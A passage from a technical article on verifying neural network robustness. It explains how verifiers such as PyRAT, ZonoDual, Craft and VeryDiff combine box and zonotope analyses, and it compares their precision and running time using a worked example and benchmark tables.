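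Intersecting the two final ranges of m, [0.5, 4.5] and [−0.25, 3.5], would also give [0.5, 3.5]. Intersecting earlier, at r, helps when a later layer uses r again. Suppose the network also computes ReLU(r) − r, which is always 0. Separate runs give it the range [−4, 4] with the box and [−0.75, 1] with DeepZ, so intersecting at the end still leaves [−0.75, 1]. A verifier that has already established r ≥ 0 gets exactly 0. Researchers in abstract interpretation call this kind of combination a reduced product, in which an analysis keeps two descriptions and uses each to tighten the other.

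### What the verifier stores

The intersection of a zonotope and a box is usually not a zonotope. For a ReLU with input range [−1, 1], the DeepZ parallelogram has corners (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). The box's condition y ≥ 0 cuts off the corner (−1, −0.5) but leaves the opposite corner, (1, 1). The remaining set has corners (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1) and no centre of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope. Any zonotope around it would include some of the points that the intersection removed.

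Verifiers therefore usually keep both the affine form and a separate interval for each neuron. PyRAT, the zonotope-based tool, runs box analysis by default. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, it intersects the box's range with the other domains at layers such as the ReLU, where the box bounds are exact and the other domains approximate. The same paper describes Libra, a verifier for fairness properties that can also combine several domains, including intervals and DeepPoly.

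To bound a linear function, such a verifier can compute bounds from the affine form and the intervals separately, then take the better one. This is fast, but the result can be looser than the bound over the intersection of the two regions. For example, if y = ReLU(x) and x lies in [−1, 1], the minimum of y − x/4 is −0.25 over the affine form's parallelogram, at (−1, −0.5), and also −0.25 over the box, at (1, 0). Neither point lies in the intersection, where the minimum is 0, the same as for the exact ReLU.

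Finding the minimum over an intersection generally takes a linear program. PyRAT has a cheaper method, based on constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes with linear inequalities on the noise symbols. For each unstable neuron it adds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which turn the parallelogram into the triangle relaxation. Subtracting a non-negative multiple of a non-negative quantity can only lower a function, so every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, and gradient ascent looks for a good choice. In the example, y ≥ 0 implies

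y − x/4 ≥ y/2 − x/4.

The right-hand side has the affine form 0.125 + 0.125ε₂, whose minimum is 0. Here a multiplier of 1/2 gives the exact bound.

An intersection is sound only if both of its parts are, since an error in either can exclude an output that the network can produce. Rounding can cause such errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that neither interval nor zonotope verifiers are sound in general for deployed networks, which compute with floating-point numbers. PyRAT can round every operation outwards, which makes its enclosures sound for the network as defined over the real numbers, but this mode is slower and does not work on GPUs.

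### Using box bounds inside the zonotope's ReLU step

The intervals can also change the zonotope itself. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* describes a modified ReLU step that intersects each neuron's zonotope range with its box range to get a narrower range [l, u]. The step then computes the DeepZ slope and error term from [l, u] and applies them to the neuron's affine form. For r, the narrower range is [0, 3], so the slope is 1 and the step adds no new noise symbol, as in the rerun above.

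The paper states that the new zonotope always lies strictly inside the one from DeepZ, but r is a counterexample. Copying the form of r gives a zonotope with range [−1, 3], while the DeepZ step gives [−0.75, 3]. The proof assumes that narrowing the range always reduces the slope, u/(u − l). Lowering u does reduce it, but raising l increases it. The modified step is still sound, but the verifier has to keep the interval bound r ≥ 0 as well.

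A steeper slope can also make a proof fail. Consider the earlier margin ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.05, for which DeepZ finds the exact minimum, 0.05, when x ranges over [−1, 1]. If a box bound raises the lower limit of x to −0.5, the modified step uses slope 2/3, and the lower bound on the margin drops to about −0.12. Applying x ≥ −0.5 to the final expression as well raises this bound only to about −0.03. An intersection is at least as tight as its parts at the layer where the verifier computes it, but later steps whose slopes depend on the ranges can break this guarantee. To preserve the guarantee, the verifier also has to finish the separate runs and compare their final bounds.

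The modified step improved DeepZ only very slightly with boxes from plain interval arithmetic. Boxes from a stronger method helped more. The paper tested this in ZonoDual, a verifier that breaks a deep network into two-layer problems linked by multipliers. Earlier verifiers of this kind solved each problem over a box, while ZonoDual uses a zonotope, which it first divides into pairs of neurons. For a pair, the zonotope is a polygon, and the minimum of any weighted sum of the two inputs and their ReLUs occurs at a corner, at the origin or where an edge crosses an axis. With n noise symbols, the polygon has 2n corners, and after intersecting it with a rectangle there are at most 2n + 9 points to check.

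In the worked network, the polygon for the two first-layer neurons is the same diamond that the joint relaxation used earlier, so ZonoDual also gets the bound r ≤ 2, where 2 is the exact maximum.

On a fully connected MNIST network, ZonoDual with zonotopes alone reached a lower bound of −5.63 after 169 seconds. When it intersected the zonotopes with boxes from BDD+, an earlier verifier, it reached a tighter bound of −4.47 after 107 seconds. In its last stages, ZonoDual merges pairs into larger groups and passes them to an exact solver, which often runs faster with the additional limits from the boxes.

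### Adding a box to a zonotope

A hybrid zonotope, in the older sense of the term, is a sum of a zonotope and a box and not an intersection. Each neuron i has the form

x̂ᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼεⱼ + dᵢηᵢ,

where the symbols εⱼ are shared and ηᵢ occurs in neuron i only. The new error symbols that DeepZ adds at a ReLU layer have exactly this property. A hybrid zonotope can therefore describe the same set as DeepZ while storing one number per neuron for these errors instead of a matrix column. The next affine layer mixes the neurons, so the private symbols become shared ones.

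*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) adapts this form to networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the values stop changing. The analysis also repeats the layer, and it can stop once a new enclosure lies inside the previous one. Checking this containment exactly is coNP-complete for zonotopes, so Müller and colleagues restrict the outer set to a CH-zonotope (Containing-Hybrid-Zonotope), in which the matrix A is square and invertible.

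Every generator of the inner set is then a unique combination of the outer set's generators. For each outer generator, the test sums the absolute values of its coefficients in these combinations. If no sum exceeds 1, the inner zonotope fits inside the outer one. The test compares the box parts separately, and treats any excess of the inner box, or any shift of its centre, as extra inner generators.

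The new containment test takes time on the order of p³ for p neurons, compared with about p⁶ for an earlier approximate test. It can miss containment but never reports it wrongly. Keeping A square also reduces precision, because the analysis must regularly replace the accumulated symbols with p new ones that describe a larger set.

Craft, the verifier built on CH-zonotopes, was about a hundred times as fast as earlier verifiers for these networks and reached 25% higher certified accuracy. Part of this gain comes from enclosing only the final values of a repeated computation, while standard program analysis also encloses all the intermediate ones.

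The term "hybrid zonotope" has since gained another meaning, which PyRAT uses. In this sense, some noise symbols can take only the values −1 and 1, so the set is a union of constrained zonotopes and can represent a ReLU's graph exactly. Each ReLU adds four continuous symbols, one binary symbol and three constraints. Bounding the output then requires solving a mixed-integer program, and so far the method works only on small networks.

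### Different analyses for different layers

A verifier can also save time by using a precise analysis only where it matters most. CROWN-IBP, which appeared earlier as a training method, does this by combining box ranges with a final CROWN pass. On the worked network, the box range [0, 4] for r shows that the second ReLU is stable. The backward pass, with lower slope 0 at the first-layer neurons, then gives [0.5, 3.5] for m, which matches the result of the intersection without needing a zonotope. But on deeper networks, the box ranges often become too wide to help much.

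*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) measured several combinations of relaxations on 32 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It used Neuton, a compiler that turns a short description of an analysis into a program that runs on whole layers at once. The table shows mean precision and typical running times for ten inputs.

| Analysis | How it works | Mean precision | Time |
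|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Intervals throughout | 23% | 0.07 s |
| ZID | DeepZ in early layers, box in the middle, DeepPoly at the end | 51% | 0.59 s |
| DeepPoly | Backsubstitution for every neuron | 74% | 2.75 s |
| PolyZono | DeepPoly and a zonotope for every neuron | 74% | 4.36 s |

The times are geometric means, and ZID's excludes a network on which it failed to finish. CROWN-IBP took 0.41 seconds but was far less precise than DeepPoly on most networks.

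PolyZono is the closest of these to a full intersection. It had the same precision as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and was slower on every one, so adding the zonotope only increased the running time. This suggests that a verifier that already runs DeepPoly seldom gains much from DeepZ. The result is consistent with the proof that DeepZ and DeepPoly are incomparable, since the experiment used a single radius for each network and at most 100 inputs at a time.

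ZID is more useful as a compromise. It was more precise than the box on 22 of the networks and faster than DeepPoly on all of them.

Singh and colleagues also varied the number of layers that DeepPoly substitutes backwards before it uses the stored intervals. On some networks, precision stopped improving immediately, while on others it kept improving up to the full depth, and the training method did not predict which would happen. Stopping at the right layer made the analysis up to 139 times as fast with no loss of precision, but someone has to find that layer for each network.

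### Choosing the analysis for each problem

Charon, which Anderson and colleagues published in 2019, makes such choices with a policy learned from a set of training problems. It alternates between searching for a counterexample and trying to prove the property. Before each proof attempt, the policy selects intervals or zonotopes and decides how many separate sets the analysis may keep instead of merging them into one. If the attempt fails, another part of the policy decides where to split the input region. The policy uses features of the current problem, such as how close the search came to a counterexample. Charon runs only one domain per attempt, which saves computation but loses any precision that intersecting domains could have added.

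The specification can also determine which extra domain is worth the added computation. VeryDiff, the verifier from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025), compares two networks, such as a network before and after some of its weights are removed. It computes a zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between corresponding neurons.

Suppose both networks compute ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1]. Bounding each network separately with DeepZ gives a range of [−0.5, 0.5] for the difference between their outputs, because each network has its own error symbol and the two don't cancel. Bounding the difference directly can give exactly 0, because the two inputs are equal and a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers.

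VeryDiff's median speed was more than ten times that of earlier tools in eight of nine comparisons on proving that the two networks' outputs differ by less than a given amount. The third zonotope did not help prove that both networks always choose the same class. A tiny difference in scores can change the class when the top two scores are almost equal, so Teuber and colleagues propose requiring agreement only where the original network is confident. VeryDiff certified 327% more queries than α,β-CROWN on this property.

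### Splitting neurons into cases

When no combination of relaxations proves the property, most leading verifiers use branch and bound. They split the problem into cases, bound the margin in each case, discard the cases they have proved, and split the others again.

Verifiers often split on one unstable neuron, treating its input as non-positive in one case and non-negative in the other. Its ReLU is then the constant 0 or the identity, and zonotopes, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation represent both exactly. A box does not, because it still discards the relation between the neuron's input and output.

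The worked network shows the difference. DeepZ, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation all give r ≤ 3, while the true maximum is 2. With a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), three cases are enough to prove r ≤ 2:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then r = b, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then r = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then r = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

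In the last case, no unstable neurons are left, but box analysis still adds the ranges [0, 2] for a and b and gets r ≤ 4. It can tighten this bound only by splitting the input region. Splitting the range of x₂ into n equal parts gives a bound of 2 + 2/n, which is 2.5 for four parts and never reaches 2.

The verifier must also use the conditions that define each case. In the last case, 2x₁ can be as low as −2 over the whole input square. But 2x₁ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂), and both terms are non-negative in this case, so r ≥ 0. PyRAT adds such conditions to its constrained zonotopes, while α,β-CROWN includes them in the bound through the β multipliers mentioned earlier.

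The network is affine once every neuron's sign is fixed. Given enough time, every relaxation that represents affine functions exactly and makes full use of the sign conditions therefore leads to the same answer. With a tighter relaxation, the verifier proves cases earlier and so needs fewer of them. The combined box and DeepZ analysis proves that m is positive without a split. DeepZ alone needs one split, at the second ReLU, which gives m = 0.5 if r ≤ 0 and m = r + 0.5 otherwise.

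The relaxation also helps to choose which neuron to split. For each neuron, PyRAT multiplies how strongly the noise symbol added by the neuron affects the output by an estimate of how much fixing the neuron's sign would change it. The coefficients of these symbols are only a rough guide. In DeepZ's form for m, the symbols of the three unstable neurons all have coefficient 0.375, but splitting the second-layer neuron proves that m is positive, while splitting just one of the first-layer neurons does not.

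### When time runs out

In practice, verifiers have a time limit and often cannot finish all the cases. The relaxation then affects the final answer as well as the number of cases. A comparison in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* suggests that a tighter relaxation may still give worse results if its bounds take too long to compute. The table gives the percentage of MNIST images that each method verified and the average time. PRIMA uses a multi-neuron relaxation, and only β-CROWN splits neurons into cases.

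| Network and ε | CROWN | ZonoDual | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100, 0.026 | 16.0% (1 s) | 28.5% (24 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
| 8 × 200, 0.015 | 25.9% (6 s) | 29.7% (26 s) | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) |
| Small convolutional, 0.12 | 15.8% (3 s) | 52.6% (38 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |

β-CROWN, which applies fast linear bounds to many cases, verified the most images on all three networks and was faster than PRIMA on each. The figures for CROWN, PRIMA and β-CROWN come from another paper, so small differences in time mean little.

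A faster implementation of the same relaxation can prove more properties within a time limit. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran the same input-splitting procedure with two implementations of DeepPoly. Their own, Scepter, works out in advance which calculations a network's architecture requires and reuses this plan for every part of the input region. In exact arithmetic, its bounds would be the same as the general version's. With 25 seconds per problem, Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA, a widely used library, timed out.

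Input splitting works best on networks with few inputs, as in the competition results for ACAS Xu, because the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Verifiers for image networks mostly split neurons instead, because a single neuron usually depends on many inputs, and fixing its sign can constrain all of them in one step.
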